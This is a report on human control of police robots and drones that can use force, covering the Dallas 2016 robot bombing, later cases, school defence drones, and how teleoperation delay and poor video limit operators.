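# Human control of police robots that can use lethal force: remote operation, kill switches and the checking of vendor safety claims

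## What robots police have and what it means to control them

A police robot is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings, processes it and acts on the world to do some part of a police officer's work. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, and Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, both use similar definitions. This definition is broad enough to cover both a 200-kilogram tracked vehicle and a drone that travels in the back of a patrol car. Most police robots carry cameras and no weapon. But in July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman. Joh calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

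A robot's operator is the person who steers it, and may be a different person from the one who authorises force. Its payload is whatever it carries, such as a camera, a gripping arm or a weapon.

### Three kinds of machine

The oldest kind of robot that police use runs on tracks or wheels and keeps people away from bombs. The British Army built the first one in 1972 to detonate suspected car bombs in Northern Ireland, according to Undark's *Robot Police Dogs Are on Patrol, But Who's Holding the Leash?* *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) cites the roboticist Robin Murphy, who says that American police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s and that the machines spread more widely in the early 2000s. They differ greatly in size. *Law Enforcement Robots Datasheet* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016) lists the 11-kilogram PackBot, which climbs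 stairs and lifts 14 kilograms with its arm, and the 200-kilogram ANDROS F6, which moves at walking pace.

Police also send these robots into buildings ahead of a search team. LAist's *Police robots* describes the practice in West Covina, California, where officers used a robot every two or three months on calls involving warrants, barricaded suspects or the SWAT team (the unit for the most dangerous incidents). They watched video from its two cameras on a laptop a few hundred feet away.

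Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, are newer. The best known is Spot, made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. It weighs about 34 kilograms, climbs stairs, and can open doors if the buyer adds an arm. Prices start at about $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including extras. Kelly describes a 2024 incident in Hyannis, Massachusetts, in which a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and caught him. According to *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a brief from CJTTEC, a technology centre linked to the US Justice Department, the machines can slip on slick surfaces, lose their footing where pavement gives way to sand, and become "confused" by an obstacle. Poor connectivity can also limit how far away the operator can be.

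Drones are the most widespread police robots. Officers carry some in patrol cars and fly them on the spot, for searches or SWAT operations. Others are kept on rooftops for drone-as-first-responder programmes, in which staff at a central office send a drone to an emergency call and watch its video, often before any officer gets there. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* reports that the programme in Brookhaven, Georgia, had over 1,700 calls in 2024, that the drone was first on the scene at 72% of them, and that the average response took 70 seconds.

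### How police got them, and how many there are

Many of the ground robots are war surplus. The US Army bought thousands for its bomb-disposal teams in Iraq. As the wars there and in Afghanistan wound down, the Pentagon gave robots away through the 1033 Program, which passes excess military equipment to civilian agencies. Gettinger and Holland Michel, then at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, found 987 items at 280 agencies in the programme's records up to May 2016. Local agencies held 597 of them, and federal agencies, chiefly the FBI, held 359. Transfers rose from fewer than ten a year before 2010 to 201 in the first months of 2016 alone.

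Surplus robots arrive in whatever condition the military left them. West Covina had ten PackBots but only one battery, LAist found, and the police in nearby Monterey Park planned to take apart five dead machines to make one or two that worked. Federal and state grants pay for some other robots. In 2023 the Los Angeles Police Foundation gave the city's police a Spot worth nearly $280,000, and New York's police bought two with money from forfeited assets.

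Nobody knows how many robots US police have. Gettinger and Holland Michel called their own count partial because it leaves out robots that departments bought without federal help. Counts based on the surplus records also differ. They list 34 items at the police department of Covina, California, while LAist, drawing on the same programme, lists 18. In 2023, Undark could find no public figure for all US police robots. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, told the magazine that there were also no data on the technology's safety or failure rate.

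More recent figures cover one kind of robot at a time. A Boston Dynamics spokesperson told Undark in 2023 that "a handful" of Spots were in public-safety work. By November 2025, the company had told Kelly that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot. The later figure comes from the seller and counts teams rather than robots, but the increase is clear enough.

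CJTTEC estimates that 1,700 US agencies use drones, while *Drones and robots*, by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), puts the number of police agencies with a drone programme above 1,200. Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025) found a police agency with drones in almost every major metropolitan area. MTAS (2026), an advisory service for Tennessee's municipalities, carried out that state's first statewide survey.

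Rooftop drone programmes are growing fastest. In *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, Lipton (2026) describes police departments as lining up to start them. Each programme needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because the pilot cannot see the drone. The FAA granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the procedure. By February 2026, according to EFF, more than 1,000 agencies had obtained one under the new rules. Some of these agencies are fire departments, however, and an agency with a waiver may not have started a programme. CJTTEC's brief puts the number of programmes in operation at several dozen.

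### Who steers, and who picks the target

The word "autonomous" covers very different things, and the most important difference for the use of force is whether a person or the machine chooses the target. In plain remote operation, a person steers every movement from a distance, usually by video and radio. In what Isaacs and colleagues call assisted teleoperation, the person still gives the commands but the machine handles part of the execution, such as keeping its balance or stopping short of a wall that the operator has steered it towards. Supervised operation is similar, but the operator names a destination, watches the robot make its way there and can overrule it. With autonomous choice of target, the machine itself decides whom to use force on.

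The Knightscope K5, a 180-kilogram camera platform that New York's police leased in 2023, can already patrol by itself. Some drones launch and fly to a call without a pilot, so one operator can supervise several. But a robot can move very independently and still play no part in decisions to use force. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, therefore grade weapons separately on mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person has chosen its target. One Samsung sentry gun uses motion detectors to pick out the target, and a person works the trigger.

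By this grading, almost all police robots today leave people to choose the target and decide whether to fire. When Gettinger and Holland Michel surveyed police robots in 2016, operators controlled most of them remotely. In 2025, Kelly described Spot as able to carry out many tasks by itself but still dependent on its operator for decisions. The Chinese AnBot, which Joh discussed in 2016, patrols independently but uses its electric riot-control device only when a remote operator gives the command.

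At least one product now on sale departs from this pattern. At a police technology fair in Jiangsu, China, in September 2026, Nexwise showed a robot dog that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that the company has trained the dog to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios, including behaviour that the software classes as suspicious or hostile. Nexwise has sold such devices to 30 Chinese cities, and Zhuhai is among the places that use the dog on their streets. A net is a less-lethal weapon, meant to incapacitate without killing. Tay was in China on a programme organised by the China Public Diplomacy Association. The demonstration at the fair does not establish that police let the robot fire unaided in service.

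The evidence on other Chinese robots is thinner or supports the opposite conclusion. *¿Jubilará a los policías humanos?* (RT en Español, 2026) describes a ball-shaped police robot with a net launcher and tear gas that runs either by itself or by remote control. RT is a Russian state outlet, and its item covers footage from Chinese state television. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that 15 humanoid robots have directed traffic and spotted violations in Hangzhou since May 2026, but human officers still handle enforcement.

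In Haiti, the deadliest recent case, people steer the drones. Since March 2025, a task force of foreign contractors from Vectus Global, working with some members of the Haitian police, has attacked criminal gangs with small explosive drones. The pilot wears a closed headset and sees the view from the drone until it explodes, as Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) explains. Human Rights Watch, in findings that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduces, counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026 and called the strikes apparently unlawful. The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), which also mentions two police officers who died when an explosive drone went off by accident at a SWAT base. The campaign has continued since, though it has slowed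 recently.

Hired contractors in Haiti are fighting armed gangs for territory, which is closer to a war than to ordinary policing, so Haiti is a poor guide to what an American city would do with a robot. It does show that a human pilot is not enough to keep force within limits.

### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" is the requirement that a person understands, decides on and can stop each use of force, and answers for it afterwards. Having a person pilot the robot does not by itself guarantee this.

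The US government has avoided the word "control", which it considers misleading and too restrictive. Under a 2012 Defense Department directive, weapons should instead allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats, who explained in international talks that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still be "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. This is a good objection to that kind of control, and it is why people who call for human control add the word "meaningful". Joh has a similar worry about police robots with artificial intelligence. A human "in the loop" may provide little control if that person cannot tell how the machine reached its conclusion.

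In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely, with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the reason for force is that a man is about to shoot, a system that would continue using force after he drops the gun fails this condition. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

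Remote operation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. A remotely operated robot responds to reasons only through its operator, so its response depends on how well the camera shows those reasons and how well the radio link carries the operator's commands. If a suspect drops his gun while the video is a second behind, the operator acts on a reason that no longer exists. Tracing can also fail without anyone noticing, as when the operator follows the order of a commander who has never seen the robot fail, and the engineers who know how it fails work for the vendor.

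Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is how far one can trust the machine's performance. A police department's direct control depends on its indirect control, because an override is only as reliable as the communication link and software it uses. A department that did not build the robot knows about both largely through the vendor's safety claims, which are statements that the product is reliable, is secure or fails without doing harm.

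Applied to a police robot, all this comes down to five questions, which fit a Taser as well as an explosive charge:

- What does the operator see? The camera's angle, the quality of the picture and the latency, meaning the delay before events reach the screen and the response takes effect at the robot, limit which facts can enter the decision at all.
- Who decides? It may be the operator, a commander who is watching the same video or working from a radio description of it, or, as with the net-firing dog in Jiangsu, the software.
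- Does the command arrive? Walls, distance and interference can delay it or swallow it, and an order to hold fire travels over the same link as an order to fire.
- Can anyone stop it? An emergency stop, or kill switch, halts a robot at once, provided that the signal gets through. If it does not, everything depends on what the makers have set the robot to do when it no longer hears from its operator.
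- Could anyone else have sent the command? Joh warned in 2016 that armed robots with some autonomy would probably be vulnerable to hacking as well as to malfunction. A takeover, in which an unauthorised person gains control of the robot, defeats both of the philosophers' conditions at once: the machine now serves a stranger's reasons, and the trail may lead back to an officer who never gave the order.

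## How police robots have come to carry weapons

American police used robots against people before Dallas, though not to kill them. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions bomb-disposal robots that had delivered tear gas and flash or smoke grenades. Remotec, the Northrop Grumman business that made the Dallas robot, offered robot mounts for a gas dispenser, a launcher and a modified shotgun, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016).

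Killing a suspect with a robot was new even to robot manufacturers. None of those interviewed for The Intercept's *How the Dallas Police Used an Improvised Killer Robot* (2016) knew of a case in which someone had turned one of their machines into a lethal weapon, though one acknowledged that its robots could be adapted to hold weapons.

### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, opened fire on police at a protest march in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians, according to Police1's *Timeline*. Police followed him into El Centro College and cornered him on the second floor, where they exchanged more than 200 rounds with him. A negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked to him for about four hours from some 30 feet away. Johnson refused to surrender and falsely claimed that there were bombs around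 the city.

The police chief, David Brown, told his SWAT team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in the line of fire. Brown said afterwards that they "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes". *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) describes a longer search, in which Jeremy Borchardt, one of the team's explosives specialists, went through the alternatives with his colleagues. Many officers had no gas masks, and tear gas would probably bring Johnson out shooting. Firing at him through the walls meant firing blind in a building full of police. One of the team's robots could hold a shotgun, but it moved slowly and Johnson might disable it before it fired.

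Borchardt then thought of a robot he had been using to place small explosive charges on doors. A much bigger charge would not need precise placement. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused because nobody knew how strong the blast would be in a closed corridor, and if the officers pulled back and the device failed, Johnson could escape and kill more people. Borchardt replied that they already had authority to use deadly force and that department orders let them use any weapon available. Hertel then agreed and told the team to start building the device while they waited for commanders to decide.

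Brown approved the plan. He asked how much explosive the team was using and told them, "Don't bring the building down." He gave no other guidance, he said in remarks quoted in DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. Borchardt steered the robot down the hallway. The team told Johnson it was bringing him a phone, iNFOnews reports, and Gordon asked open-ended questions to keep him talking. The explosion killed Johnson at about 1:28 a.m.

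The same man therefore proposed the weapon and drove the robot, and the man who authorised it set almost no conditions. The team had contained Johnson by about 10 p.m., so the police had more time to decide than Brown's "15, 20 minutes" suggests. Thompson writes that the police were not certain they had cleared the building of students and teachers, and DW reports that two students were hiding there.

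The main dispute is still whether the police could have waited. Johnson was cornered and cut off from the public, and critics argued that the officers had time. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, Gordon defends the decision, saying he had come to believe that Johnson wanted to die that night and might charge the officers. Talk of bombs also made waiting look riskier. But the ruse with the phone gives anyone who remembers Dallas a reason to distrust the robots that police send in earnest to talk to suspects.

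Sources differ on which robot it was. The department first named a Remotec F-5, but Brown corrected this to the Andros Mark V-A1 a few days later, according to AlterNet's *Just One Year Ago, Dallas Robot Killer Was Used to Deliver Pizza* (2016). James also gives the Mark V-A1, which this report accepts. The robot weighs about 360 kilograms and has cameras and a gripping arm.

It is less clear how Dallas got the robot. Brown said the department had bought it in 2008 for about $151,000. Records behind MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* suggest the department got it in May 2016, and MuckRock describes it as military surplus. Thompson mentions a robot that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had lent the team a couple of months before the attack. The team had several robots, so these accounts may not all be about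 the same one. The date matters because officers would have known a robot they had owned for eight years much better than one they had used for two months.

In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Prosecutors in Dallas County must present every police shooting to a grand jury, as CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* explains. The public learned little from the outcome about how the police had reached their decision. Officials had refused requests for the surveillance video and the transcripts of the negotiation, and body-camera footage was not released until 2021. Brown said that he would do the same again. Dallas police still had the option in 2023, a spokesperson said in Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas*.

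### Dixmont, June 2018

Two years after Dallas, police in Maine used a robot to set off an explosive at a house with Michael Grendell inside. Grendell, who was in a psychotic episode, had shot at his neighbour and then at police, and the standoff lasted about 20 hours. Police meant the explosive to drive him out, but it brought down the whole building, according to NECN's *Maine Man Sues After House Blown Up in Police Standoff*.

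Grendell's dog and a kitten came out of the dust first, and then Grendell walked out alive (Bangor Daily News, *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man's house*, 2018). Police then shot him three times, but he survived. iNFOnews reports that he came out with a rifle, while Bangor Daily News' *Police blew up his house and shot him* (2019) says he allegedly picked up a firearm after he emerged.

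Grendell sued 18 members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's office in federal court. He argued that they had not waited for a negotiator trained in mental health crises and had no proper warrant to use a bomb. His lawyers sought $120 million. He settled for $400,000, the most Maine law allows against a government body, according to Bangor Daily News (2022), so no jury judged the tactic.

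Unlike the police in Dallas, the police in Dixmont did not mean to kill, but an explosion that flattens a house can easily kill the person in it. The officers' intent was a poor guide to how dangerous the charge was. This mattered four years after Dixmont, when San Francisco's police asked for permission to use explosives in a similar way.

### Oakland and San Francisco, 2022

A new California law required police departments to get their local governing body to approve a policy on military-style equipment, so departments had to write down what their robots were allowed to do. Two departments raised the possibility of lethal force.

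The discussion in Oakland, at a police commission subcommittee meeting on 21 September 2022, concerned a disruptor. Bomb squads use this tool to disable suspicious packages with pressurised water or a blank shotgun shell, but it can also fire live rounds. "We are looking into that and doing more research at this time," Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz told The Intercept, in remarks that Fox News repeated. Government Technology reported that the department was still interested despite a civilian oversight board's objections.

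It is unclear how the proposal ended. KPFA's *Oakland PD's Robotic Shotgun*, a radio programme from that October, refers to the department's "brief consideration" of the idea, but in July 2023 the Dallas Observer described Oakland as still pursuing a similar policy. There is no sign that Oakland ever armed a robot.

San Francisco went further on 29 November 2022, when its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to allow police robots to use potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. An early draft of the policy barred police from using robots to exert force against anyone, but the police department had this changed, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots* (2022).

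The San Francisco Police Department had no armed robots and no plans to put firearms on any, according to its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). It wanted permission for a robot to carry an explosive charge that would break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" an armed person there. The department classed this as an intermediate level of force, or a higher one if it caused serious injury or death, so the classification depends on an outcome that nobody knows when giving the order. In the earlier Dixmont case, the outcome went far beyond the plan.

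The policy allowed only three officers to give that order: the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations. Both the department's statement and the policy text, reproduced in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022), list these three. NBC Palm Springs (2022) mistakenly reported that one of two senior officers would have to authorise lethal use.

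The approval lasted a week. Dozens of people protested outside City Hall on 5 December, TribLive reports, and the board reconsidered it the next day. The supervisors first voted 6 to 5 to strike a modification that set stricter conditions for lethal force and named the officers who could authorise it. That alone would have restored the policy's earlier wording on deadly force without banning it. They then cancelled that vote and passed a new amendment, 8 to 3, which struck the same modification but added the sentence "robots will not be used as a deadly force option". Five supervisors who had supported lethal robots in November changed sides, including Aaron Peskin, who proposed the ban.

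All 11 members then approved the amended ordinance. They also sent a separate version, limited to the robot policy, back to committee, leaving the question open. The ban may also have a gap, because it covers robots as a deadly force option, and the police had classed their breaching charge as intermediate force unless it seriously hurt or killed someone.

### Lubbock, September 2024

In Lubbock, Texas, an operator used a bomb squad's robot to pin a man to the ground. The man, Felix Delarosa, had barricaded himself in a motel room and shot at officers, as the local radio station KFYO confirms in *Lubbock Man vs Bomb Squad*. Police sent in the robot only after a police sniper had shot him, according to JOE's *The moment police robot tear gasses man and runs him over* (2024), which draws on a local television report.

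Delarosa threw what looked like a sheet over the robot to keep tear gas out of the room. The operator shook it off and released the gas. Several minutes later Delarosa crawled out the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him, according to a news report reproduced in Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. Police charged him with aggravated assault against a public servant.

The robot carried tear gas for use against people, but the operator also used the robot's own weight as a means of force. A rule that covers only weapons attached to a robot would not cover this use of its weight.

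No American police robot is known to have killed anyone since Dallas. The Dallas Observer found in 2023 that the tactic had not spread, and Police1's coverage of the tenth anniversary in July 2026 mentions no second death. Nobody keeps a full count of police robots or of how police use them, so the evidence is press coverage. However, a killing by robot would be hard to keep out of the news, so the lack of reports is fairly convincing.

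The Dallas Observer suggests that police would seldom blow up a bomb-disposal robot because the machines are expensive and few standoffs make doing so look sensible. The second reason is more persuasive, since a department would not necessarily lose its robot. CNN reported that the Dallas robot still worked after the blast, with minor damage to its arm.

### Drones built to use force

Some companies have designed drones to use force from the start. Axon Enterprise, which makes the Taser, was developing a Taser-carrying drone that schools could use against attackers. In 2022 its ethics board resigned en masse and the company halted the work. The board had worried that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*.

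Four years later, another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, brought a similar idea to schools. The company, which also goes by the name Campus Guardian Angel, keeps drones about the size of a pizza in boxes in school corridors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they can flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles an hour. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) gives a top speed of 50 miles an hour in hallways. The drones are less-lethal weapons, which can still kill, although the company calls them nonlethal.

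A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button. Pilots in Austin, roughly 1,000 miles from the first school, then fly the drones using the drones' cameras and detailed maps of the building. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the response team includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, former emergency dispatchers and former SWAT officers. The team sends information to the police on their way to the scene. A company pilot, rather than a police officer, appears to choose whom to spray or ram, unlike in every other case here.

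The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. Its founder, Justin Marston, says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, before police can usually arrive. The drones can break some windows but cannot fly through closed doors, which a school in lockdown is supposed to have. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alarms at once, so a gunman may have moved before anyone works out where he is. Another consultant, Curtis Lavarello, worries that a pilot will hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker.

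By July 2026 at least nine schools were due to get the system: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 students and a planned 39 drones, was the first to install it. The drones were in place there by mid-October, according to Roebuck (2026) in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. Florida approved $557,000 for its three-school pilot and, before the drones had been used against any attacker, another $564,000 for the following year.

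Nobody had used the drones in a real shooting when Education Week printed Blad's report in its 1 October 2026 issue. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they could also be used if a student pulled a knife, but would not be used to break up a schoolyard fight.

### What anyone could have tested beforehand

Police improvised the weapon in Dallas, so nobody could have tested the whole arrangement beforehand. Officers had no failure rate to consult and had to rely on judgement. The team had set off a charge of that size indoors in training, where it could retreat safely, and had used a robot to place small charges on doors. But the training material that Dallas released to MuckRock consisted of seven slides from April 2003, none of which covered arming a robot. In body-camera footage described by Dallas Observer, officers discuss having a second robot ready in case the one they had chosen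 "goes down again", which suggests that it had already failed at least once.

Police in Dixmont and Lubbock used tools they already had for a new purpose, as Oakland's police considered doing with the disruptor. Test results for such tools may well exist, but they cover the original use. A bomb squad needs to know whether a robot can climb stairs and hold its grip, and has no particular reason to test what happens when it drives onto a person. Even a safety feature can become a danger. Freezing when the radio signal is lost is the right response next to a bomb, but it would leave the robot on top of a person it had driven onto. A good record in bomb disposal is therefore weak evidence that a robot can use force safely, although it is the evidence a department is most likely to have.

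This excuse doesn't apply to purpose-built systems such as Mithril's drones or the Chinese robot dog that fires a net. The vendor knows what the machine is for and can test the weapon, radio link and operator together before selling it, and a buyer can ask for the results. Mithril has run simulations and flown its drones around mannequins, but mannequins don't run, and a demonstration doesn't include the hundreds of frightened students among whom a pilot would have to find one attacker. Florida plans to judge its trial by the number of violent incidents, response times and surveys of whether people feel safer, none of which would show how often a drone pilot targets the wrong person.

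## Remote operation: what the operator sees and how commands reach the robot

An operator who cannot see the robot controls it through a loop of video and commands. The robot's camera takes a picture, a computer compresses it to reduce the data sent, a radio or internet link carries it to the operator, and a screen displays it. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves a joystick. The command then travels back over the link, and a motor turns or a weapon fires. Each step adds to the total delay, called latency, so the operator is always responding to an out-of-date picture.

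### Where the time goes

The most complete measurements come from remote driving. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, put motion sensors on two steering wheels, one in a test car and one at a driving station in a nearby building. They also timed how long a light in front of the car's camera took to appear on the driver's screen. Over a commercial 5G phone network in Luxembourg, the steps took roughly this long:

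| Step | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture | 120 |
| Car's computer prepares the video | 39 |
| Network carries the video | 15 |
| Operator's computer unpacks it | 11 |
| Screen displays it | 8 |
| Operator notices, decides and reacts | not measured |
| Steering wheel's movement becomes a signal | 5 |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 |
| Network carries the command | 10 |
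| Car's steering moves | 270 |
| Total without the operator | 498 |

Provost and colleagues could not measure the camera and steering delays directly, so they estimated each by subtracting the delays of the other steps from the total. Together, the camera and steering account for almost 400 of the 500 milliseconds. The network adds only 25, which is why switching from 4G to 5G saved less than 20. A vendor's promise of a fast connection therefore concerns only a small part of the delay.

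A police robot would have a different total delay. A drone's small motors should respond much faster than a car's steering, which has to move heavy parts. But the car was standing still in an open car park, and a robot inside a building would rarely have such a good connection.

The video half of the loop is a better guide, because a drone's video goes through the same steps. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured 150 to 160 milliseconds from camera to screen in a laboratory. The 5G network in Modena, Italy, would add 18 to 20. They consider this fast enough for remote driving, although they cite a usual target of 100 to 150. Better engineering can reduce the delay. The system described in *TeleMultiStream* (2026) cut the time for compressing each picture from about 20 milliseconds to 4, and in one measurement the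 total from camera to screen was 60.

A latency figure can also leave out steps. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), an experiment with a four-legged robot, measured how long the system took to acknowledge a command, but not the delay in the picture that participants saw. Both measurements are legitimate, but anyone comparing two products needs to know which one each vendor is quoting.

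None of these figures includes the operator's reaction time. If the operator reacts in a quarter of a second, which is quick for someone who has to make a decision, the loop in Luxembourg grows to three quarters of a second. It would still take nearly half a second if the motors responded instantly.

### How far everyone moves in the meantime

The distance something covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. The table uses three speeds: 60 miles an hour (26.8 metres a second), reported for Mithril's school drones; 5 metres a second, for a person running; and 3.5 miles an hour, which the New York City Police Department's policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) gives as the top speed of its Spot robot.

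| Delay | Drone at 60 mph | Running person | Spot at 3.5 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 seconds | 1.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.2 seconds | 5.4 m | 1 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 13.4 m | 2.5 m | 0.8 m |

The delay figures come from other systems, so the delays on Mithril's drones may be shorter or longer. The Washington Times (2025) gives the drones' top speed as 70 miles an hour, at which a drone covers more than six metres in 0.2 seconds. If the video is 0.2 seconds late and a student steps out of a doorway five metres ahead of a drone at that speed, the drone will reach the doorway before the pilot sees the student.

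The target moves too, and one metre is about twice the width of a person. A pilot who aims at the image of a running attacker may therefore send the drone to a spot the attacker has left and another student has just reached. A skilled pilot can aim ahead of a moving target, but this works only while the target keeps going the same way. Slowing the drone also helps, but it uses up the time the drones are supposed to save.

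A ground robot is so slow that its own movement during the delay matters little. The danger is that the situation changes in that time. For example, a hostage may step in front of the suspect.

### Steering and aiming with a delay

Experiments show that people notice the effects of a delay well before it reaches half a second. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. The first statistically significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that suggests harder mental work.

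The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect at shorter delays. Participants were also free to slow down, and Chen and colleagues interpret their lower speed as a deliberate way of keeping control. A bomb technician can do the same, but a pilot trying to reach a gunman within 15 seconds can slow down much less.

Performance can also collapse suddenly as delay increases. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) reports 180 simulated drives in which software steered a car at 30 kilometres an hour using only delayed video. The car completed every route with a video delay of 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half at 225 milliseconds. The software was correcting for where the car had been, so it steered too far one way, then too far the other, and the car began to swing from side to side.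 Adding a delay to the commands made this worse. A human driver would anticipate and slow down, so the exact threshold does not apply to people. But the result suggests that a system that works well in a demonstration may be close to the delay at which it fails.

The closest evidence on aiming comes from computer games. Liu and Claypool (2023), in *The Impact of Latency on Target Selection in First-Person Shooter Games*, asked 39 people to shoot a figure that jumped and changed direction as human players do. Each additional 100 milliseconds of delay added about two seconds to the time they needed to hit it twice. Earlier work that they cite found that a delay of 50 milliseconds affected people selecting fast targets, while delays of up to about 150 milliseconds caused no trouble with slow ones.

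Game designers have ways to compensate for network delay, and two of them together removed nearly all of its effect in Liu and Claypool's experiment. One rewinds the game to the moment the player fired and counts a hit if the target was in the sights then. This is impossible with a real weapon, because the shot hits whoever is there when it arrives. The game also had only one target in an empty room, so a player who missed lost only time, whereas a missed shot in a school corridor may hit someone else.

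Operators may remain just as confident as the delay grows. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested remote control of a robot that operates on blood vessels, and operators' median confidence was 6 out of 7 at all three delays. An operator's sense of control therefore can't replace measuring the delay.

### What the picture leaves out

Video can reach the operator quickly and still give a poor view. A single flat camera has a narrow field of view and lacks the depth cues that two eyes provide, as *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (2026) explains, so operators have to judge distances largely from experience.

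*SPOT* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot unrelated to Boston Dynamics' Spot, tested these losses separately by removing one feature of the operator's display at a time. Without depth, operators misjudged how far the robot's grippers were from an object and needed several tries. When the picture swung with the robot's body, they had to keep reorienting themselves. With a narrow view, they lost sight of one object while dealing with another and had to search for it, which caused the largest delay in a task involving several objects. An armed robot's operator could lose sight of a bystander in the same way.

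Low resolution makes it harder to identify people. *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments using footage of a university football match, filmed from a drone flying no higher than 15 metres. In the first, 40 students compared stills from the drone with a good portrait photograph and decided whether they showed the same person. When both images did show the same person, the students were right 48% of the time with the drone's own camera and 37% with a second camera, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

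Even teammates often failed to identify the players. Ten of them named 36% of the players they knew and mistook another 27% for someone else. Video did not raise the share of correct names, and only three of seven players recognised themselves in it. In the last experiment, 60 strangers judged the players' sex, race and age, half of them from drone stills and half from portraits. The group with drone stills got the sex right 63% of the time, and the group with portraits 99%.

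Cameras have improved since 2017, and a drone in a corridor gets much closer to people than one above a football pitch. A pilot flying a drone in a school has to recognise the person with the gun but does not need to name anyone. Bindemann and colleagues did not test whether viewers could tell a gun from a phone. Their results still give reason not to assume that an operator who can see a person can also tell who it is.

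A connection slightly too slow for the video it carries can make that video nearly useless. In the blood-vessel study, reducing the connection from 40 to 30 megabits a second lowered the median rating of the video from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale. The speed needed depends on the system, and Provost and colleagues' car sent only about 1.4 megabits a second. The NYPD's own policy lists trouble transmitting images among the problems of police ground robots, along with restricted camera angles and poor lighting.

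### Walls, basements and crowded radio bands

Radio signals weaken as they pass through brick, concrete and metal. They also reflect off surfaces, so copies of a signal can arrive at slightly different times and interfere with one another. In a basement, the surrounding earth blocks many of the remaining paths. DroneXL (2025), a trade site, warned that a school's thick walls, metal lockers and multiple floors would cause such problems for drones flown from Austin. The warning was based on flying experience and included no measurements.

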